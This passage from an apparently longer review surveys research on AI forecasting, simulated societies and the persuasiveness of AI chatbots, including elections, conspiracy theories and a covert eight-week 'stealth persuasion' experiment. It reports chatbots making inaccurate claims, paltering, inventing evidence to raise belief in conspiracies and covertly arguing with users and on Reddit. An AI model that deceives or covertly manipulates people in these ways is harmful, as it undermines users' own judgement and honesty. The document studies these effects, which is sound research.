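That assumption matters for forecasting too, because a model's errors about individuals cancel fully in an average only if they are unrelated. Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 25 points. If they are unrelated, the error in the average across 10,000 people has a standard deviation of 0.25 points. If the errors for every pair of people have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation is 2.5 points, and adding more people barely reduces it.

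Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) showed how copying affects a real group in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, usually called the Music Lab experiment. They invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors chose without any information about other people. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", each of which showed how many times each song had been downloaded in that world alone. All eight began with no downloads.

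Popular songs became more popular where people could see download counts, and which songs became popular varied more from one world to another. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among visitors who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. But the worlds had the same songs and, on average, the same kind of visitors, so even someone who knew average tastes perfectly could not have predicted the winner in a given world.

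This makes collective outcomes hard to forecast, but it may make them easier to influence. If a few early choices can decide which song wins, someone who fakes those choices can decide it too. Salganik and Watts tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) by reversing the download counts partway through the experiment, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall.

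*Steering the Herd* (2025) studies a subtler method. A planner controls how precise each person's private information is, and people also learn from the choices of those before them. In theory and in simulations with language models, a planner that accounted for how each choice influences later ones moved opinion far more than one that considered only the next person. Nobody has shown the same result with human participants, and the method requires control over people's private information.

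Some outcomes are hard to predict even when people cannot see and copy others' choices. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. They had almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected since the child's birth. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship and about 5% in the other outcomes, only slightly more than a simple model with four variables. The challenge predates today's language models, and its data came from surveys and interviews. It is good evidence that extensive data on a family does not necessarily make its future predictable, but someone who wants to shift an average may not need to predict what happens to each family.

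### Forecasting world events

More recent results on political and economic events look better for AI systems. ForecastBench is an ongoing test in which AI systems give probabilities for events that have not happened yet. It compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting such events. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a straight-line extrapolation by the same researchers in which AI systems match superforecasters around late 2026.

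In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. On questions from prediction platforms, it was the first system to rank above the median of the superforecasters' forecasts. The institute could not reject the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate (p = 0.41). This is weaker than showing that they are equally accurate, especially since only 57 of the superforecasters' questions from those platforms have resolved.

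Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that the old baseline becomes less reliable over time and plans a new human round for autumn 2026. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters also beat the bots in four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025 on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Those contests are too old to show how the newest systems compare.

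It is also unclear how much of the forecasting skill comes from the AI systems themselves. On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gives forecasters the platform's current probability, or price, which already combines many people's judgements. In an independent reanalysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating this price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters, who also saw the price, scored 75.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, while answering 50% to every question would score 50. This does not show that the best systems copy the price, because the baselines are weaker than Cassi, whose methods are partly private.

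A manipulator needs to know how to change an outcome, and even a perfect forecaster of events would lack that knowledge. For example, a system could correctly give the heater rules an 80% chance of failing without knowing what would make two board members change sides.

### Testing policies on simulated societies

Simulated societies seem useful for steering real ones, because an operator can change a policy and watch what happens. Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce built an early one for *The AI Economist* (2020), before language models were good enough to play the citizens. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses, and learned by trial and error how much to work. An AI planner learned to set taxes that improved a combined measure of equality and productivity by 16% over a standard formula from economics. When paid human players replaced the workers in a simplified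 version, the AI's taxes did about as well as the formula on that measure.

In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays both the planner and 100 workers. One worker is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. The workers choose their hours, and after each simulated tax year the planner adjusts the tax rates based on incomes and welfare. Welfare under the planner's final schedule was 93% higher than under the actual US schedule. A systematic search starting from the planner's schedule raised the gain to 114%.

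The 93% gain is weak evidence about real taxpayers, because it depends on how Karten and colleagues defined welfare. They subtracted a penalty whenever a simulated worker was dissatisfied with its taxes, and set the penalty so that a mismatch of one tax bracket halved the worker's utility. For a typical worker, the planner improved welfare largely by removing this penalty. They matched the spread of workers' skills to census data, but measured the gains entirely inside the simulation.

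They also argue that their approach is less vulnerable to the Lucas critique, since the simulated workers adjust to each tax schedule and can vote to replace the planner. Letting the workers adjust is better than assuming a fixed response, but it answers the critique only if they adapt as real workers would, which nobody checked.

Simulations of societies built from language models are often poorly checked. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers on such simulations. Only 12 used comparison with human data as a main check. Many others relied on whether the behaviour seemed believable or whether a familiar social pattern appeared. Larooij and Törnberg concluded that even the most rigorous checks did not show the simulations to be accurate enough for their purpose. In one simulation of Reddit, an early like or dislike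 influenced later simulated users more strongly than it influences real people. This is a serious error for forecasting crowds because it exaggerates the copying that made the Music Lab worlds diverge.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a run with a thousand language-model agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. The paper replaces each agent with a simple stand-in fitted to a small number of the model's answers. Running on a laptop, the stand-ins reproduced the large-scale behaviour of eight published simulations. A campaign could therefore afford to try thousands of strategies in simulation, but if the original simulation has not been validated, using stand-ins does not make it more accurate.

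### How much must a manipulator know?

Friedrich Hayek gave a general reason to doubt central control in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). The knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. An installer, for example, knows which houses on a street have unsuitable wiring. Much of this knowledge never reaches a central office, and some of it changes before it could. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it.

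James Scott, a political scientist, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments simplify what they govern so that they can measure it, and in doing so may destroy things they never measured. His opening example is German scientific forestry, which replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree. The first crop did very well, but later plantings did much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil fertile.

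Language models weaken Hayek's argument somewhat, because they can process far more local description than any ministry could read. But they still lack knowledge that nobody has written down or that people reveal only when they have to pay for something. The baseline models in ForecastBench illustrate his point, since they depend on prices.

However, Hayek and Scott were arguing against people who wanted to plan a whole economy or landscape. A manipulator usually wants one result and may not care what else it damages. Scott's foresters did get their timber from the first planting. For a narrow aim, a reliable way to influence the system and quick feedback can replace a full model of it, much as a thermostat can keep a house warm without information about its walls.

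The campaign can be badly wrong about the size of advertising's effect and still succeed, as long as it is right about the direction. Suppose it wants to lower average support for the heater fees from 50 to 45 points. It assumes that each block of advertising lowers support by 1 point, and after every poll it buys one block for each point still to go. If a block actually lowers support by only half a point, the gap still shrinks from 5 points to 2.5 after the first round and 1.25 after the second. If a block lowers it by 1.5 points, the first round takes support to 42.5, further than the campaign needed.

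*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) offers some mathematical support for relying on feedback. It proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn as they go will reach a performatively stable point however people respond to them. But stability only means that the predictions fit the data, and as the bank's borrowers showed, a stable point may be far from what anyone wanted. To reach a chosen outcome, a manipulator has to measure that outcome and adjust its actions in response.

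The measurements are often poor. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.5 points on this scale, so the campaign couldn't detect the last 1.25 points. The method also assumes that the effects last until the next poll and that the other side doesn't respond with its own advertising. A platform that observes millions of users every day is in a much better position than a campaign with a monthly poll.

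Institutional decisions give the least feedback, because many happen only once. Opponents of the South Coast rules could count emails every day and learn which appeals produced more of them, but they had only one vote from which to learn how many emails it takes to change a board member's mind.

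## How persuasive are AI systems in conversation, and why?

The campaign in the last example needed to lower support for the heater fees by 5 points, and it had only advertising to work with. In experiments, chatbots have shifted people's views by that much or more in a single conversation.

Hause Lin and colleagues ran such experiments on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland and reported them in *Nature* in December 2025. A chatbot argued for one of the candidates in a national election, and participants knew it would try to persuade them. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). Voters in all three countries moved towards the candidate they had liked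 less (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

Factual claims about policy were more persuasive than arguments about personality, but some of those claims were wrong. Nature Asia (2025) reports that in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. It also quotes a commentary in which Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know", even when the models are told to be truthful.

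*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* the same day, examined the causes of such effects. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. On average across all the versions tested, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

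### What makes a model persuasive

Larger models tend to be more persuasive, but post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds, can matter more than size. Owning the largest models therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with ten times as much computing power is about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two releases of GPT-4o that are thought to be equally large differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than this trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

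The team also adapted the method described earlier for choosing among a hundred campaign messages, using it to choose each chatbot reply. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the predictor picked one. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. One small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o releases. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

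The model's instructions also made a difference. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Human campaigners use moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Both techniques did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

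The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The team checked 466,769 claims, largely with an automated fact-checker, and rated 81% of them accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

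The false claims were probably a by-product of pushing models to give more facts, not a cause of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up evidence, it was no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, though, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. A model pushed for more facts may start making false claims because it runs out of true ones.

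A chatbot that disagrees with people does not necessarily change their minds. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of either party. The conversations changed how warmly participants felt about the parties but did not measurably change their positions on the issue, even when the chatbot took the opposite side. The conversations were short and were designed to study feelings between the parties, not to persuade. Participants had also chosen issues that mattered to them, and opinions on such issues are presumably harder to change.

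### Against human persuaders

How much AI changes a campaign depends partly on whom it replaces. In early experiments, AI was not clearly more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference between AI and human persuaders of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied between the studies far more than chance would explain. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the models tested are now old, and 7 of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation.

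In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger opponents. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, the partner argued for one of ten British policy positions, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuasive conversation typically lasted 14 minutes.

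The best persuaders in each group could win £1,000, except the laypeople, who competed for £10 bonuses. The table gives each group's effect on opinion and AI's lead over the group, both in points.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
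| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Even the most persuasive individuals do not seem to have outperformed AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater, and none of the estimates was higher than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group.

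Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which may be due to chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

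When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take 1.7. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each one, whereas the unrestricted AI sent 294 words almost instantly. The match was not perfect, because conversations with the restricted AI averaged 6.4 turns and those with the coached debaters averaged 4.7.

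The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which kept AI-written text out of the human replies but prevented people from using prepared answers. A canvasser with prepared answers could probably do better than these experts did. The result is also limited to text conversations between strangers. A neighbour or doctor whom someone already trusts might be more persuasive than any of the people in the table.

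### Why volume matters

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length matter because they increase claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect.

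People's ratings of the conversations fit this account. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only about half as much. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between human and AI persuaders was small and could have been due to chance.

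Additional claims seem to add less persuasion as their number grows. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the AI was slowed, it made 25 fewer claims. At that rate, its persuasive effect should have fallen by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. The comparison is rough because the models and issues were different. Still, diminishing returns would help explain why debaters who made far fewer claims were not further behind.

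The evidence does not establish that the claims cause the persuasion, because no one has varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. The slowed AI sent shorter messages, at longer intervals, with fewer claims, and any of these changes could have made it less persuasive. In an analysis that included the numbers of both claims and words, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion, which is evidence against length being the whole explanation. The R² is also higher across 13 averages than it would be across individual conversations, because averaging removes most of the differences between people.

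The coached debaters are a more specific problem for the account. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to each of their conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between 4 and 5. They were as persuasive as the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims, so something other than the number of claims must have helped them.

If claims do cause the effect, they could work in several ways. Each claim might make the case slightly stronger. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without judging the claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish between these possibilities with their data. The difference matters for telling persuasion from manipulation. A resident convinced by one good reason among thirty uses her own judgement much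 more than one who gives way because there were thirty and she had no time to check them.

### Does truth have an advantage?

People in these experiments were bad at noticing false claims. In the contest between AI and experts, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. If this holds generally, a chatbot could be as good at spreading falsehoods as at correcting them.

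*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. The experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so the results are changes in belief from before to after the conversation, and the chatbot's arguments may not have caused all of the change. In earlier experiments of this kind, however, beliefs in such control groups hardly changed.

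On average, GPT-4o was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth. A version without safeguards raised belief in the theories by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against them. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so its safeguards did not stop it from raising belief in the theories. One participant thought the government might be using chemtrails, chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. This person's belief started at 49, rose to 99 after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and fell to 10 after GPT-4o corrected that evidence in a second conversation.

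Truth did have some advantages that the averages don't show. In the experiment without safeguards, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. People were also reluctant to spread theories they had come to believe. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguing against the theories cut the proportion of people who would share a supportive post by 24 percentage points. Arguing for them raised it by at most 9 percentage points, depending on the model, and even that increase could have been due to chance.

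When Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them. The increase was smaller partly because GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, it was also about a third less effective than without the instruction.

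The remaining effect is harder to deal with because most of the claims behind it were accurate. The model picked suggestive facts and left out the context, which is called paltering. A fact-checker might approve every sentence, as with the heater-letter summary that put asthma last.

Newer models differ widely in their willingness to invent evidence to persuade people. Costello and colleagues gave four of them permission to do so. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude had the largest effect of the three that complied, although it had the smallest share of false claims (41%, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini). The differences in persuasion among these three were small relative to the margins of error, but there is no sign that making more false claims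 helped.

Corrections worked well. After talking to the unguarded GPT-4o, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the chatbot had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief in the theories fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But the correction came straight after the deception and included an admission of it, which people running a campaign would have no reason to make.

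### How much does it help to know the person?

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that tailoring an argument to a person makes it more persuasive. In the study, 900 people took part in short online debates against another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic personal data about the participant. The working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), lists these data as gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

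With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the other person's agreement. This means that when GPT-4 and the human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (odds of 1.81 to 1, where even odds are 1 to 1), not that it changed opinions by 81% more. Without the information, its odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues found no evidence that the information helped human debaters.

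Personalisation added much less in the larger 2025 study of 19 models. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, some of which used both nine demographic and political facts about each person and the person's own account of their views. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

The larger study is the better guide to the average effect. Salvi and colleagues had only about 150 debates in each condition, and their direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data only just reached significance (p = 0.04). Small experiments that just pass this threshold tend to overestimate effects. Personal data may also have mattered more because the debates were structured or the model was older. Chatbots may gain little from a profile because people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation.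 A chatbot with no data on a resident can still respond to her worry about the price of a heater when she mentions it.

On this evidence, detailed research on an audience does little to help a chatbot decide what to say, though Edward Bernays expected such research to be useful. It might still help a campaign decide whom to talk to. Costello and colleagues estimated how much a person's belief in a conspiracy theory would differ depending on whether they heard the case for it or the case against it. The difference was 17.5 points for the quarter of people who were hardest to move and 39.1 points for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, and frequent users of AI moved less. Politics, religion, race and age made no reliable difference, so the data that campaigns usually hold might not identify the people who are easiest to persuade.

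### Getting people to act

A campaign against the heater fees also needs people to write to the board or attend the meeting. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this kind of action, with 14,779 adults in the UK. A chatbot tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

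In the first experiment, how much a chatbot changed people's attitudes was almost unrelated to how many signatures it gained, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue changed attitudes the most but was the least effective at getting signatures, adding 16.2 percentage points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

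This may be because the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Supporters may need only a prompt to sign, rather than the reasons a doubter needs. However, 15 combinations and eight strategies are few data points for estimating a correlation. Signing rates also varied little between strategies, so a modest link with attitudes could have gone unnoticed. The claim-density account may therefore explain how AI changes people's answers on a scale but not how it gets them to act.

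AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the last experiment of the contest with experts, 18 canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7p per person and Claude by about 21p. Hackenburg and colleagues had told Claude to explain what an individual donation achieves, which bears directly on the decision to give. The sums were small, and the experiment did not test how the same canvassers would have done in person.

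### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of the people who had talked with experts and AI systems rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months for both Claude and the canvassers.

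Earlier follow-ups are consistent with a fairly quick decline. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Most of the changes in feeling that Kim and colleagues produced had disappeared by then. Researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase an effect, and unpaid people may be unwilling to spend 14 minutes on even one.

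A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before a vote. A resident who argued with a chatbot when work on the South Coast rules began would probably have mostly returned to her old opinion by the time the board voted, although her name would still be on any petition she had signed right after the conversation.

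## Does AI persuasion move public opinion outside experiments?

Most people in the experiments described so far talked with a persuasive chatbot because researchers recruited them to. Outside experiments, residents can ignore a campaign's texts about heater fees, and someone who uses an AI assistant for recipes and emails may not mention air pollution for months. The effect on public opinion therefore depends on both how many people hear the argument and how much it changes their minds.

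### An eight-week field experiment

The most direct evidence comes from a preregistered field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a custom chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation openly devoted to arguing against their view.

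Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The overt effect is similar to those in earlier experiments. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, it would be 9 points, close to the average of 9.4 in the 2025 British study of 19 language models. The small stealth effect therefore can't be explained by Kalla's participants being unusually hard to persuade.

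The stealth effect is small and may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. This margin is calculated from the sample size and is not Kalla's own interval; adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. The stealth effect could therefore be anywhere from a slight move in the wrong direction to 0.12 standard deviations, or about 3 points on the same scale. Even the top of that range is well below the overt effect.

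A small average could mean that people resisted the chatbot's arguments or that they seldom heard them. The 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the stealth chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If only one person in five mentioned it, the whole effect would have to come from that fifth, at an average of 0.17 standard deviations each, nearly half the effect of the overt conversation. If nearly everyone raised the subject every week, the same average would mean that the arguments hardly worked. Real users also talk mostly about other things, so the distinction matters little for predicting how a stealthy assistant affects opinion on one policy, but it matters a great deal when everyone is suddenly asking about that policy, such as a new fee in the week before a vote.

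The study covered one area of policy for two months, so it did not test the effects of years of use or of an assistant that leaned the same way on many related subjects. The stealth chatbot argued its position only when the topic came up, whereas a more aggressive one could steer conversations towards it. It also argued against what each person already thought. People with no opinion might be easier to move, and an assistant that reinforced people's existing views might make them more committed without changing their side. The overt conversation came at the end, so its effect had much less time to fade than the effect of anything the stealth chatbot had said in the first week.

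Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. This argument is strong for general-purpose assistants but weaker for a campaign that sends millions of texts, since the campaign needs only some recipients to answer.

### Getting people to listen

The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that a message changes people's opinions only if they both receive and accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part for language models and thinks the hard part is getting people's attention.

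The cost of reaching people also makes the savings from AI far smaller than the difference in price between a chatbot's time and a canvasser's. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching voters, persuasion by language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million would therefore persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000.

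Response rates from the 2026 midterm campaigns show how small the audience for overt persuasion can be. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, from CBS News, reports that the Democratic firm Vector Political said it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about one conversation for every 86 texts, though the share of people who replied would be higher if many received several texts. If all 35,000 conversations had the same effect as Kalla's overt conversation, about 7,350 more people would have agreed with the campaigns immediately afterwards, across all the places where the firm worked.

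Some people may also object to being canvassed by a machine. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most studies measure attitude change among people who are required to see a message, not whether people consider the contact legitimate. They report that people in their preregistered experiment in the United States and Britain judged outreach less legitimate when it tried to persuade and when it used AI. A campaign could therefore persuade one voter while annoying several others who never reply.

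The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason for doubt in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are not gullible, because they compare what they hear with what they already believe and consider whether the source is competent and means well. On his account, propaganda and advertising mostly fail when they contradict what their audience thinks. Field experiments in American elections provide some support. In 2018, David Broockman and Kalla combined 49 such experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

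Mercier expects people to respond to good arguments, and a chatbot can supply many of them, so his account is compatible with chatbots being persuasive. Costello and colleagues likewise start from evidence that strong arguments move people more than weak ones. But their chatbot also used invented evidence to raise belief in conspiracy theories, which is hard to explain if people reliably detect bad arguments. The resistance Mercier describes may depend on people having time, a reason to be suspicious and another source to check.

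Effects also fade, and opponents respond. David Rand, who worked on the 2025 experiments in *Nature* and *Science*, said that about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). He added that any effect lasting a month is comparatively rare in social science. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse a chatbot's effect. In an election, the other side has a strong incentive to offer corrections, though it may not know who needs them.

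### What the midterms can tell us

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI persuasion worked well in practice, some sign of it should have appeared by now. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messages would have produced a late swing towards the party sending them, which the polls would have partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted with chatbots responded, and 10–20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more.

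Tadepalli also looks at foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five it documented scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

This evidence makes a very large effect unlikely, but the advertising figures are weak evidence about conversation. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* describes nearly 300 advertisements, many of which altered real photographs and videos or showed scenes too absurd to believe. One showed a candidate defacing a Bible with a crayon. Such advertisements are very different from a chatbot that answers a voter's objections with thirty facts. The elections also had no comparison group, so we cannot rule out that Republicans would have lost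 by slightly more without the advertisements. A poll that was wrong by four points could not detect a half-point swing.

Reports of failed covert operations have a different weakness, because they cover only the operations that somebody caught. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist, told CNA that some attempts might have gone unnoticed and that targets have an incentive not to publicise them. Hidden AI accounts have argued with the public before. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the tactics of AI agents that researchers ran covertly on Reddit in a field experiment that was later discontinued. But a covert operation still has to reach people to influence them. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles, and an operation so small that nobody notices it will usually not change average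 opinion across a country.

The reach of AI persuasion is growing, however. Spending on AI-generated advertisements was about $50,000 in 2024, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. CBS News reports that a growing number of campaigns are trying chatbots, although the consultant Katie Harbath called them "still very much in the experimental stage". The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think-tank, called the midterms the first American election with AI built into every major social media platform. That last change may matter most, because a built-in assistant already has an audience in the platform's users.

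### The arithmetic of reach

A method that barely affects each person can compete with a powerful one if it reaches many more people. To a first approximation, the average change across the public is

share of people reached × effect on each person reached.

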